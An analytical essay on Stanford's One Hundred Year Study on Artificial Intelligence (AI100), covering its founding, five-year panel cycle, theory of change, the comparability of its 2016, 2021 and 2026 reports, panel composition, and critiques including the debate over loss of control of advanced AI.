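# Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100): its design, theory of change and critics

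## What is AI100, and how is it supposed to do good?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a programme at Stanford University that assesses the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. It started in December 2014 and is meant to last at least a century. Every five years a committee recruits a new panel of experts, who spend about a year writing a public report and then disband. The panels have published three reports, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. AI100 has no power to make anyone act, so whether it does any good depends on what governments, companies, researchers and the public do with its reports.

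### From Asilomar to Stanford

AI100 grew out of a much smaller exercise. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He wanted a largely internal reflection, the field thinking about itself, according to Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*. (Barbara Grosz of Harvard was the first chair of AI100's governing committee and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired its first panel, so theirs is an account from the people in charge.)

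*Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), which people at AI100 call the framing memo, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The AAAI panel split into three groups, which studied the near term, more speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. In February 2009 the members met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to compare their findings. They were optimistic overall about AI, but they also listed worries. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), a slide deck from December 2016, summarises these as a possible jump in the competence of machine learning, "criminal AI", and unsettled liability for autonomous systems. Members disagreed about how much to fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The last finding listed in the deck was that the exercise would be worth repeating.

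Horvitz thought many of the panel's questions were too big for a single study, and he wanted a programme that would keep returning to them. He proposed a hundred-year study to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted the idea that June.

Schaffhauser's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* reported at the launch that Horvitz and his wife Mary pay for AI100. The money is an endowment, which Horvitz described as lasting "for as long as Stanford exists", so committees don't have to raise funds for each new report. Besides funding the programme, Horvitz conceived it, wrote its founding document and then sat on its governing committee until 2019. Slides that AI100 presented in 2015 fairly label the document the "Donors' 'Framing Memo'".

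### Why a university, and why a hundred years

Horvitz chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host for such a long study. He picked Stanford, where he had earned his doctorate, for its record in AI research and its strength in other subjects he expected the study to need, including law, medicine, ethics and neuroscience. Russ Altman, the Stanford bioengineer who guided the early work, told Schaffhauser that nobody can say what "artificial intelligence" will mean in 50 or 70 years, "but it's a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around".

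Altman's remark also explains much about the design. The founders fixed a process and left the topics open, expecting later committees to choose new ones as AI changed. Horvitz similarly argues for the study's length on the grounds that the opportunities and problems are hard to anticipate, so someone should keep looking for them, with a record of what earlier people saw. This is a good argument for a study with no planned end but a weaker one for choosing one hundred years, and the endowment has no such limit anyway.

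### The five-year cycle

A Standing Committee and a Study Panel do most of AI100's work. The Standing Committee is permanent, but its membership rotates. It started with seven members, chaired by Grosz, and had 13 by 2021, when Stone was chair. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, chairs it now. Each Study Panel exists for only one report. The framing memo also provides for a faculty director at Stanford, who oversees administration and the programme as a whole. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now houses AI100.

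A round goes like this:

1. The Standing Committee decides what the next study should cover and writes a charge, which is a short brief for the panel.
2. It recruits a chair and the other members.
3. The panel works for about a year, then delivers a report with assessments and recommendations and presents it in public.
4. The committee takes the findings to the organisations and people it thinks should hear them, and stays available to discuss what they imply.
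5. Stanford keeps the reports, deliberations and related papers in a digital archive open to the public.

In practice, the process has been less orderly. Grosz and Stone recalled that the first committee expected to have several years to prepare, but concluded within months that AI was entering daily life too quickly to wait that long. It hurriedly assembled a panel, which brainstormed online, drafted several sections in a full-day session at a conference in February 2016, and chose its main messages at a last meeting in July.

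The second round took longer to prepare. The Standing Committee's preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) describes two preparatory workshops held in 2019, which the committee chose from more than 100 proposals. One was about predicting human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other was about AI in caregiving. The panel started in autumn 2020 and never met in person because of the pandemic.

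| Published | Title | Chair | What the panel covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | Peter Stone, University of Texas at Austin | Eight areas of life in a typical North American city, up to 2030 |
| September 2021 | *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* | Michael Littman, Brown University | 12 "standing questions" meant for later panels too, and two questions from the workshops |
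| November 2026 | *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* | Michael Wooldridge, University of Oxford | 12 standing questions and two "deep dives" |

The 2016 and 2021 panels had 17 members each. Details of the third round come from *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Stanford HAI's notice of a talk Wooldridge gave at Stanford on 18 November.

### What Horvitz wanted studied, and what he expected

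The framing memo contains 18 topics, most of them phrased as questions. Some are broad, such as how AI will affect work, law and warfare. Others are oddly specific for 2014. Horvitz asked whether a system that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine. He also asked what happens to elections when someone can tune a system to change people's votes without their noticing. He described malware that would draw inferences about a person across several devices, run experiments to improve its skills, and then steal. Other topics have no obvious policy use, such as whether machines might one day be conscious.

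He gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its dangers. He wrote that useful AI methods already existed in healthcare, education and transport but hardly anyone was using them, and that in medicine this delay was causing unnecessary deaths. He expected that such missed opportunities would "likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced" about AI's uses and influences. He gave no estimate in the memo to support this, so the claim is best read as an informed hunch from someone trained in both medicine and computing.

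In a separate entry on loss of control, Horvitz asked whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system, how that might happen, and what they might do beforehand to make it less likely. He thought researchers might show that the feared outcomes are infeasible or find measures that reduce the odds. Either result would ease anxieties, which he wanted addressed "even if they are unwarranted". Elsewhere in the memo, he worried that premature fear of losing control could slow or stop valuable research.

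This leaves out the possibility that a panel might conclude that the danger is real and that nobody has a good remedy. In that case an honest report would raise anxiety, and should. This omission was easier to overlook in 2014 than it is now. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the 2026 panel's takeaways that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

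### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to produce its intended effect. Horvitz, Grosz and Stone described AI100's aims and procedures but not such a chain, so the one below is reconstructed from the framing memo and the 2018 column. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

1. **Experts assess AI.** The panellists build AI systems or study their effects for a living. The assumption is that this makes them good judges of where the field is going. Horvitz left the matter open himself, since one of the memo's questions is how well people had predicted AI's advances in the past. Part of Wooldridge's talk, going by the Stanford HAI notice, was about why insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling up existing methods.

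2. **Readers drop their misconceptions and learn what the panel recommends.** Grosz and Stone hoped to replace ideas from science fiction with a realistic picture. They cited the philosopher James Moor's observation that in ethical arguments people mostly agree on values and disagree about facts. A great deal hangs on that. If Moor is right, an accurate account of AI should settle many disputes. If people are really arguing about who gets the profits or who bears the risks, it will settle few of them. There is also the danger of correcting people in the wrong direction: in the same column Grosz and Stone put "general-purpose AI" on the science-fiction side of the line.

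3. **The committee carries the findings to decision makers.** In 2021 the Standing Committee named four audiences: the general public, industry, governments, and AI researchers with their institutions and funders. Some of the outreach is modest. Besides the Stanford talk, the 2026 report was due for discussion at a museum in Bonn, as Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, announced. The step works only if the people who hear the findings have the power to act and have not already decided. Grosz and Stone pointed to early signs of attention from governments, including workshops at the White House science office.

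4. **Later panels learn from the archive.** Here the assumption is that each new panel will read what its predecessors left and find it comparable with its own work, which is why the 2021 charge introduced the standing questions. Horvitz promised an archive of deliberations as well as reports. That matters, because a finished report records what a panel concluded and usually hides what its members argued about, and the arguments are what a later panel would need in order to work out why a forecast failed.

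5. **Early action prevents harm and speeds up useful applications.** This requires that people can see harms coming while they are still cheap to prevent. It also requires that the two goals mostly fit together. Sometimes they do: a hospital may adopt a diagnostic tool sooner if someone has tested it properly. But a rule that holds back a risky product for a year may hold back a useful one too, and then a panel has to choose. Horvitz's view of the costs of delay suggests which way he would have leaned.

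If the third step fails, AI100 can't claim credit for the fifth. The first and fourth could still succeed, and they would produce a record of what well-placed people believed about AI at five-year intervals, which would be useful to historians and forecasters even if no minister read the reports. The founders wanted both the guidance and the record, which require different things from a panel. Guidance has to address whatever is urgent in the year it appears, while a record is more useful the less its questions change between reports.

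## How far can reports written five years apart be compared?

Readers can compare the 2021 and 2026 reports question by question, but the 2016 report is harder to compare with either. The first panel wrote about a typical North American city and divided its life into eight domains: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, work and entertainment. It looked back about 15 years and forward about 15, to 2030. The 2021 panel dropped this layout and answered a list of questions about AI and its effects worldwide.

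The Standing Committee introduced the standing questions to make later reports easier to compare. AI100's 2021 preface gives as the motive Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. The commitment was fairly loose, because the charge "suggested" questions that future panels "could potentially" answer. The 2026 panel did answer 12 of them, as many as the 2021 panel, and AI100 calls them "the same standing questions". The 2026 report replaces the two workshop questions of 2021 with two "deep dives", on geopolitics and on scaling (building AI with ever more data and computing power).

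### The twelve questions

The table gives the standing questions in shortened form, with the gist of the 2021 panel's answers from AI100's report.

| | Question | Answer in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which pictures reflect progress in AI? | One picture in each later chapter |
| 2 | What are the most important advances? | Language models, image processing, and machine learning in everyday products |
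| 3 | What are the most inspiring open challenges? | Systems that generalise, detect causes and notice social norms |
| 4 | How much better do we understand human intelligence? | Better on groups and the brain, but consciousness is still largely a mystery |
| 5 | What are the prospects for more general AI? | Progress, but fully general systems are "still far" off |
| 6 | How has public sentiment changed, and how should we inform people? | More attention, much of it to exaggerated claims; researchers should hold conversations with the public |
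| 7 | How should governments act? | Adapt faster; few have regulated AI specifically |
| 8 | What should academia and industry each do? | Industry leads investment and attracts researchers, who need its data to study AI's effects |
| 9 | What are the most promising opportunities? | AI that complements people's strengths; summarising and chat |
| 10 | What are the most pressing dangers? | Treating AI as a cure-all, biased decisions, disinformation |
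| 11 | How has AI affected socioeconomic relationships? | Very little so far |
| 12 | Does "building in how we think" work in the long run? | Researchers will probably need both hand-built and general methods |

Even when the wording stays the same, what people understand by it can change. The 2021 panel encountered this problem when it reviewed the 2016 report, as its charge required, and added annotations wherever a comparison seemed useful. These appear online as pop-up notes and links in the old text. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) summarises them and points out that the two panels used words such as "bias", "privacy", "security" and "safety" differently. The 2016 report listed developing safe and reliable hardware for vehicles and service robots as a challenge, whereas the 2021 panel was more concerned with social harms, which it did not regard as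 merely technical problems.

Four of the questions are about whatever is "most" important, inspiring, promising or pressing, so a panel can only answer with a short list. If a danger appears in one report but not in the one before, it may have grown, or the earlier panel may have ranked it too low to include. The 2021 panel's summaries of its answers mention cybersecurity once, as something financial institutions use AI to improve. Five years later, it is "a major area of risk" in the takeaways that Smith lists. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relates that the 2026 panel had evidence for this, including AI systems that found serious flaws in code. Most of the change is therefore probably real, but the two lists alone couldn't establish that.

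Loose wording makes the reports harder to compare. Brown University (2021), Littman's employer, announced the second report by saying that AI had "made the leap from something that mostly happens in research labs". AI100 advertised the third as an account of "how AI moved from research labs into schools, workplaces, and public life". Both descriptions can be true, since far more people use AI now than in 2021, but a reader couldn't tell from them alone how much had changed between the two reports.

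Some of the 2021 material should be easier to compare with later reports, because a later panel can repeat the counts. The 2021 panel counted over 60 countries with national AI initiatives, 24 that allowed autonomous vehicles in limited settings as of 2020, and one, Belgium, with a law on autonomous lethal weapons.

The answer on grand challenges also offers one of the cleaner comparisons in the series, because it uses goals that the computer scientist Raj Reddy set for the field in 1988, before either panel existed. The 2021 panel judged that researchers had fully or largely met some of them, such as a world-champion chess machine and a telephone that translates, but that others, such as mathematical discovery, were still open. By 2026, according to the takeaways, mathematics was among the fields that AI was "already transforming".

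Even the first question, which seems lighthearted, could work well for comparing reports. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E produced one of the 2021 pictures from the prompt "a stained glass window with an image of a blue strawberry". Any later panel can give the same prompt to a new system and print the results side by side.

### The same questions to different people

AI100 calls itself a longitudinal study, one that repeats its observations over time to measure change. Some longitudinal studies follow the same people, for instance by interviewing one group of children every few years into middle age. AI100 is closer to a repeated cross-section, in which researchers ask different people the same questions each time, as opinion pollsters do.

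Pollsters can compare surveys of different people because they take large random samples from the same population, so chance differences between the samples mostly cancel out. AI100's panels had 17, 17 and 12 members, and a committee chose them by hand. Each panel also gives one agreed answer to a question, so readers can't see how far its members differed or judge whether the gap between two reports is any bigger than the gaps within one.

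A changed answer may therefore reflect changes in the world, in the panel or in how the panel read the question. These causes are hard to separate in the first two reports. ActuIA quotes Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in law and economics who sat on the 2021 panel, as saying that the 2016 report was "very focused on technical progress" and that the second showed "a much greater concern" about risks. Littman and colleagues attribute the shift largely to events, writing that many harms were "no longer hypothetical". That explanation has some support, since by 2021 people were using deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) for sexual abuse and identity theft.

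But the Standing Committee had also expanded, adding expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and it based the new panel's charge partly on two workshops meant to bring in scholars from those fields. If the expanded committee had run the first round, the 2016 report would probably have expressed more concern too, though nobody can say how much more.

Some people have stayed involved from one report to the next. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales served on the 2021 and 2026 panels, and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology served on those of 2016 and 2021. Stone chaired the first panel and later the Standing Committee, and McIlraith was a member of the committee in 2021 before she became its chair. They can tell newcomers what an earlier panel meant by its answer. Many members are new, though, such as Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, whom Winter names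 as a co-author in 2026.

A jointly written report doesn't show whether Walsh changed his mind between 2021 and 2026. AI100 could find out with little effort by asking all former panellists to answer the standing questions again whenever a new panel starts work, separately and before they see the new report. This small study of the same respondents within the larger one would help distinguish changes in the world from changes in the panel's membership.

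Each panel also reads its predecessor's work. Stone saw this as a strength, and told GeekWire that the 2021 report "links closely with the 2016 report". This makes the series more coherent, but it also means the answers aren't independent, since a panel may stay near the old answer out of caution or move away from it to have something new to report.

### General-purpose AI

The 2016 panel mostly set generalised intelligence aside. Grosz and Stone explained in 2018 that the panel had concentrated on systems specialised for particular applications, and they described generalised intelligence as "much further from realization".

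The 2021 panel wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems" but had made important progress on three abilities. Systems could learn without people labelling the examples for them. A single system could learn to solve problems from many domains without extensive retraining for each, and systems were getting better at applying what they had learned on one task to another. In a 2026 statement quoted by Constantin, Wooldridge said that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

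Wooldridge was talking about tools that are useful for many purposes, while the 2021 panel was talking about fully general systems. Someone could believe today that such tools are everywhere and that fully general systems are still some way off. Comparing the two statements directly therefore exaggerates how far general-purpose AI moved from a distant prospect to daily life in eight years. Part of that change is real, because millions of people now use one program for jobs that once needed many.

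Wooldridge's premise is also slightly inaccurate, because the 2021 report did discuss the predecessors of today's tools. It covers GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and similar systems, which could already write "news stories, poems, fiction and even computer code". Their output was often indistinguishable from a person's. The panel thought that these systems lacked "deep understanding" of the texts they processed, and that this fundamentally limited their use in many sensitive applications.

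The comparison is decent evidence that insiders underestimated how useful this line of work would become, and how soon. It can't show how close AI has come to full generality, because the panels' short answers don't set a threshold for it. The 2021 panel came nearest to a testable forecast when it wrote that AI would "likely remain very far from human abilities" without a tighter connection to the physical world. Since then AI has transformed software development and mathematics with very little of that connection, which seems to count against the forecast. A defender could reply that "human abilities" include physical skills, such as carrying a tray through a crowded room.

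### Jobs

The 2016 panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term, and to create new kinds of jobs. The 2021 panel found that AI had "not been responsible for large aggregate economic effects", and that globalisation, the business cycle and the pandemic had all mattered far more. By 2026 the evidence on entry-level work was mixed, and Stanford HAI describes the evidence on AI's effects on work generally as "contested". Constantin reports that the 2026 panel found AI's economic impact was still not visible in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

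The last two panels gave much the same answer about the economy as a whole, but that answer has a different meaning in 2026. The 2021 panel suggested that the effects might be small because AI was still confined to narrow parts of the economy. That explanation is much weaker now that AI is widely used. Perhaps the gains take years to appear, or the statistics miss them, or they really are small. The 2026 takeaways also describe investment in AI as "propping up parts of the U.S. economy", so the spending certainly shows up, but the panel couldn't find the return on it.

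The 2016 forecast that AI would likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term is harder to judge. Suppose a law firm starts using AI for document review it used to give to new graduates. It dismisses nobody, but the next year it hires four graduates instead of ten. AI has replaced a task, as the panel expected, but six people don't have the jobs they would have had. Whether this counts for or against the forecast depends on whether "jobs" means existing posts or future openings. The panel also gave no date for "near term". The evidence so far is consistent with the forecast, but many other outcomes would have been too.

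To learn more, researchers would have to compare hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the beginners' work with hiring in occupations where it can't, and allow for everything else that affects hiring, such as interest rates. The AI100 reports can summarise such research, but comparing two of the reports can't replace it.

### Driverless cars

The 2016 panel wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". The 2021 panel reported that "predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving failed to materialize", although autonomous vehicles had begun operating in selected places. In 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive almost all other cars.

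A reader in 2021 would have judged the first forecast a failure. Today a reader in San Francisco might call it a success, while one in rural Ohio might not. Comparing the three dates shows that the technology did arrive, but later than the 2016 panel's "soon" suggested. The comparison can't settle whether the panel was right, because nobody defined "soon" or "commonplace". The panel was looking ahead to 2030, so the fairest time to judge it will be the fourth report, due in 2031.

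A forecast with a number, a date and a probability would be much easier to judge. Suppose the panel had given a 70% chance that driverless vehicles would make at least a tenth of car trips in large North American cities in 2030. Forecasters often grade such statements with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The panel would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% to everything would always get 0.25.

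One score means little, since a good forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should still be wrong about three in ten of them. A dozen scores from each report would begin to show whether AI100's panels predict better than chance. So far the panels have made few forecasts that anyone could score this way.

Cars also illustrate a drawback of the 2021 redesign. Transport was one of the eight domains in 2016, but in 2021 it became one item among many in the answer on important advances, and a future panel could leave it out without breaking any rule. The same goes for education, entertainment and the other domains. The standing questions made later reports easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with the first.

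### Military AI

One of the 2026 report's main findings has no counterpart in the 2016 report. In the takeaways that Smith lists, the 2026 panel calls military AI "a transformative force" in current wars and treats its earlier state as "hypothetical". The 2016 panel considered military uses outside its scope. The 2021 panel used them as a case study in its answer on what governments should do, and the Standing Committee noted in that report's preface that opinions were still evolving.

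The first report leaves out military AI because of a decision about scope. The second includes a case study of it, and the third describes it as a transformative force, so someone reading the reports in order might wrongly conclude that military AI grew from nothing in ten years. The subject wasn't new to AI100 even at the time of the first report, since Horvitz's framing memo had listed warfare among its topics in 2014.

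"Hypothetical" is a poor description of 2021 too. Belgium had already legislated on autonomous weapons by then, and Littman and colleagues wrote that the US defence department's investments had helped to spur some of the most important recent advances in AI. Military AI may well have changed enormously since, but measuring the change will require procurement records, accounts of particular wars and other evidence from outside the series. A later panel could use the same sources to work out what armies were doing with AI in 2016, but not what the 2016 panel would have predicted.

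## Whose judgement do the reports express?

Each AI100 report is a text that 12 to 17 specialists were all willing to sign. The Standing Committee picks the specialists, most of whom worked in the United States in the first two rounds. The weight their shared view deserves depends partly on how they combined their opinions into one text.

### From many opinions to one text

The 2016 panel had no earlier report to copy. Its members brainstormed which parts of city life AI seemed most likely to change within 15 years, and kept refining the list. They then revised their drafts several times so that the general public could follow them. Grosz and Stone explain that the panel's main messages became callouts in the margins. The panel also wrote an executive summary and a five-page overview for people who wouldn't read the rest, and these short versions have the least room for qualifications or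 disagreement.

The acknowledgements published with the 2021 report give some indication of how the second panel handled disagreements. Members thanked Stone for negotiating "clever solutions to the not-uncommon differences of opinion". They also thanked the Standing Committee for comments on everything from tone to word choice, so the people who had set the questions and recruited the authors also helped to edit the report. This probably improved the prose, but it isn't independent review. The panel also thanked 22 colleagues for pointers and feedback on technical issues such as AI in healthcare, but this outside help was more limited.

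Neither of the first two reports includes a dissenting statement, and none of the 12 takeaways from 2026 records a disagreement. The 2021 report says that its authors disagreed fairly often, but not what they disagreed about.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, has a more formal channel for outside comment than AI100 does. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who gave technical feedback to its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Bengio therefore didn't choose everyone who commented on the report, although this doesn't guarantee neutrality, because governments have interests of their own.

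### The case for insiders

AI100 openly presents its authors as insiders. In the 2021 preface, the Standing Committee named the study's "insider's" perspective and its repetition over time as the two features that made it unique. A Stanford HAI notice about the 2026 report also describes the committee as "AI insiders around the world".

There is a good case for this, because people who build AI systems know how they fail and which impressive demonstrations depend on careful preparation. Grosz and Stone gave the example of someone who sees a car drive itself and concludes that a machine should also be able to fold laundry. The inference feels natural because people can do both, but in 2018 the two tasks needed very different algorithms. The warning against such inferences was fair for the systems of the time, though general-purpose models have since weakened it.

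A joint text also protects readers from one expert's enthusiasm. If an economist, a roboticist and a lawyer all accept a sentence, it has survived objections from three fields. This helps a civil servant who has to brief a minister and can't tell which of two disagreeing professors to believe.

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) recommended the 2016 report to readers as "a thorough review of the state of the art". This praise was not fully independent, because Bart Selman, one of the roadmap's two leaders, had chaired the Asilomar study with Horvitz.

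### The case against consensus

The opposing argument is about expert panels in general and doesn't depend on any particular critic of AI100. Its premises are that consensus favours the middle of a field, that insiders share assumptions and interests, and that the process loses minority views that later prove right.

An invented example shows the pull towards the middle. Suppose 17 panellists estimate the chance of some disaster. Twelve say 1%, three say 10% and two say 50%. The median is 1%, and a sentence that all 17 can sign will probably call the disaster unlikely. But the average is (12 × 1 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 50) / 17, or about 8%, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know that. The two panellists who say 50% may well be wrong, but nobody reading the joint text would know that anyone held that view.

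The 2016 panel went further than consensus required. Grosz and Stone report that it deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, which were common in the popular press, because it wanted a "balanced and sober assessment". That aim is reasonable, but a view isn't more accurate because it lies between two others. The two extremes also overlap in AI, since people who expect very capable systems soon are optimistic about the technology but often pessimistic about its effects. A panel that discounts both extremes may therefore discount the same people twice, and those people turned out to be closer to the truth about the speed of progress.

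AI100 has itself provided evidence that insiders share mistaken assumptions, since part of Wooldridge's talk was about why they had underestimated scaling. Most outsiders underestimated it too, so being an insider may not have caused the mistake. But the mistake still weakens the claim that insiders are especially good at predicting what comes next.

AI100 also recruits from a fairly small circle. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, sat on the 2016 panel, then on the Standing Committee, and helped lead the AI Index, an annual data report that began within AI100. Morgan Currie and Karen Levy helped organise the 2019 workshops and then joined the 2021 panel. Horvitz, Stone, McIlraith and Vincent Conitzer, who have all served on the Standing Committee, wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a list of ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice. Each of these people is well qualified, and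 familiarity makes collaboration easier, but people who have worked together for years are less likely to surprise each other.

The panels' interests may have influenced what they emphasised, but clearly didn't dictate every recommendation. In one callout, the 2016 panel warned that poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation would be "a tragic mistake", and in another that society was underinvesting in research on AI's effects. A panel of AI researchers and company staff could be expected to like both messages. In 2021, Stone, who chaired the committee, and Hiroaki Kitano, a panellist, both had posts at Sony AI, which the report disclosed. But few companies would welcome the 2016 panel's call for AI systems to be open to reverse engineering, so that disinterested academics, government experts and journalists could check them for fairness, security and privacy.

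### Loss of control as a test

The best real case for the premise about lost minority views is the possibility that people lose control of very capable AI systems. Horvitz listed it as a topic to study in the 2014 framing memo. Two years later, the first panel reported that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible".

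Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked that last remark in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that superhuman AI was impossible, and he complained that the panel gave no argument or evidence for the claim. He suspected that researchers called such machines impossible to avoid the uncomfortable question of how to control them, and that the field was uniting to defend itself against what it took to be attacks. His guess about motives is hard to check, but his complaint about the missing argument is strong. Russell is also an insider who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so his criticism shows that the report left out a prominent view within AI.

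The panel was more dismissive of superintelligence than the consensus in the field. Oren Etzioni, a panel member, asked fellows of the AAAI in 2016 when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% thought it would take longer, and 25% answered "never". These answers support the panel's view that nothing was imminent, but not its view that superintelligence was "probably" impossible, since three quarters of respondents thought it would come eventually.

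The 2021 panel's answer on the most pressing dangers concentrated on harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions and disinformation, and had no heading on loss of control. A 2026 takeaway was that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". As Smith lists it, this takeaway doesn't identify the risks, so it would be wrong to read it as a claim that people are losing control of AI. A separate takeaway on cybersecurity comes closer to that concern, because it distinguishes people abusing AI from harms that powerful systems "might cause" themselves.

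Defenders of the earlier panels can reply that a panel should be judged on the evidence of its day. In 2016 AI could beat a champion at Go and label photographs, but no system could write a substantial program from a description in plain English. A panel that predicted disaster from those systems would have been guessing, and AI100 might have lost its credibility if the guess had been wrong.

This reply works for the claim that AI was not an imminent threat, which still looks reasonable, but not for the claim about impossibility, which even the evidence available in 2016 didn't support. It also doesn't explain why the 2016 report covered the subject so briefly, since a danger can deserve study decades before it is imminent.

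Since then, some of the people involved in AI100 have taken the danger more seriously in public. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Horvitz signed it, as did Gillian Hadfield of the 2021 panel and Peter Norvig of the 2026 panel. Melanie Mitchell, also of the 2021 panel, argued in a public debate in Toronto that June that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Hadfield and Mitchell may not have held these views so firmly in 2021. If they did, a paragraph explaining their disagreement would have been more useful to later panels than a sentence both could accept.

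Opinion in the wider field has moved too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The survey used a different question from Etzioni's, so comparing the two doesn't show how far opinion shifted.

### North America and the rest of the world

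Grosz and Stone said the first report focused on North American cities because the panel's compressed schedule left too little time to do justice to the variety of cities and cultures around the world. They also conceded that the haste had left the panel "less geographically and field diverse than ideal", as some readers had pointed out.

Lack of time explains why the panel covered only one region. The panel probably chose that region because its members knew it best, as 14 of the 17 worked at American institutions. The Standing Committee still expected the findings to have wider relevance. Some probably did, such as those on medical data. Others would have looked odd in Lagos or Dhaka, where a report on transport in 2030 might have given more space to minibuses and motorcycle taxis than to private cars.

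The table counts members by their main institution at the time. For 2026, it covers only the seven members, out of 12, whom Constantin and Winter name in their articles.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 (seven of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country** | | | |
| United States | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Other countries | Canada 1, India 1, Israel 1 | UK 2, Australia 1, Canada 1, Japan 1 | Germany 3, Australia 1, UK 1 |
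| **Discipline** | | | |
| Computing, engineering and natural science | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Law, social science, humanities and policy | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| **Sector** | | | |
| Universities and research institutes | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Companies | 3 | 3 | 1 |

(The 2021 report gives no institution for Terah Lyons, who therefore appears only under discipline.)

The seven aren't a random sample, because Winter wrote for a German institute and naturally named the Germans. But they show that at least five of the 12 members in 2026 worked outside North America, compared with four of 17 in 2021 and two of 17 in 2016. So the panels have become more international, whoever the remaining five members are.

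The mix of disciplines changed most between the first two reports, when the share of members from outside computing and the natural sciences rose from three in 17 to nine in 17. The share can't have risen further in 2026, because it would be only six in 12 even if the other five members and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who studies how people and machines behave together, all count as social scientists. The insider objection was therefore strongest against the 2016 panel, though it could become somewhat stronger again if the other five are mostly computer scientists.

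Other changes also suggest that the study is becoming less American. Wooldridge, at Oxford, is the first chair from outside the United States, McIlraith runs the Standing Committee from Toronto, and geopolitics has its own section. The 2021 committee was more American. Nine of its 13 members worked only in the United States, and the other four worked at least partly in Canada, Australia or Britain, including Conitzer, who divided his time between Duke and Oxford.

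Most of this widening has been towards other rich countries. Nobody on the first two panels worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America or China, nor do any of the seven members named in 2026. The lack of members working in China is awkward, given the 2026 finding that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate the development of the most advanced AI. A panel based in Oxford or Berlin can describe Chinese policy, but will find it harder to judge which official statements people in Beijing take seriously.

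For Africa and Latin America, the loss is more likely to be in the choice of questions. The same takeaway mentions international concerns about who will have access to leading AI technologies. In a country that imports all its AI, losing access could be the most pressing danger, since a foreign company could withdraw a system that local hospitals depend on. Someone who works there would be more likely to argue for putting that danger first.

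Political obstacles don't fully explain these gaps. The advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include nominees from Brazil, Chile, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the United Nations' scientific panel has members from all five UN regions. Governments can nominate people more easily than a university can recruit volunteers for a year of writing. But AI100 had five years to prepare its third report, so it no longer has the excuse it had in 2016.

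### The public's say

The 2026 panel found that AI is reshaping billions of lives, "yet the public has had little say in how it is developed and deployed". According to a *Financial Times* article that Stanford HAI lists, the panel also argues that people should treat deploying AI as a collective choice and that society has to stay involved.

AI100's procedures give the public little say either. Members of the public are mostly involved at the end, as readers or event audiences. The 2019 workshops were a partial exception, because the committee wanted them to draw on people from business and the public sector as well as scholars, but researchers and practitioners still proposed the topics.

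The finding can still be right, because experts can notice that other people have no voice, just as an all-male committee can correctly report that women are underpaid. Much of the work also needs experts, since a random group of citizens couldn't say whether developers are running short of good training data.

Several of the standing questions aren't technical, though. Which dangers are most pressing, which opportunities are most promising and what governments should do all depend partly on what people value and who would be worse off. A machine-learning researcher has no special authority on whether a town should accept higher electricity prices in return for faster drug discovery.

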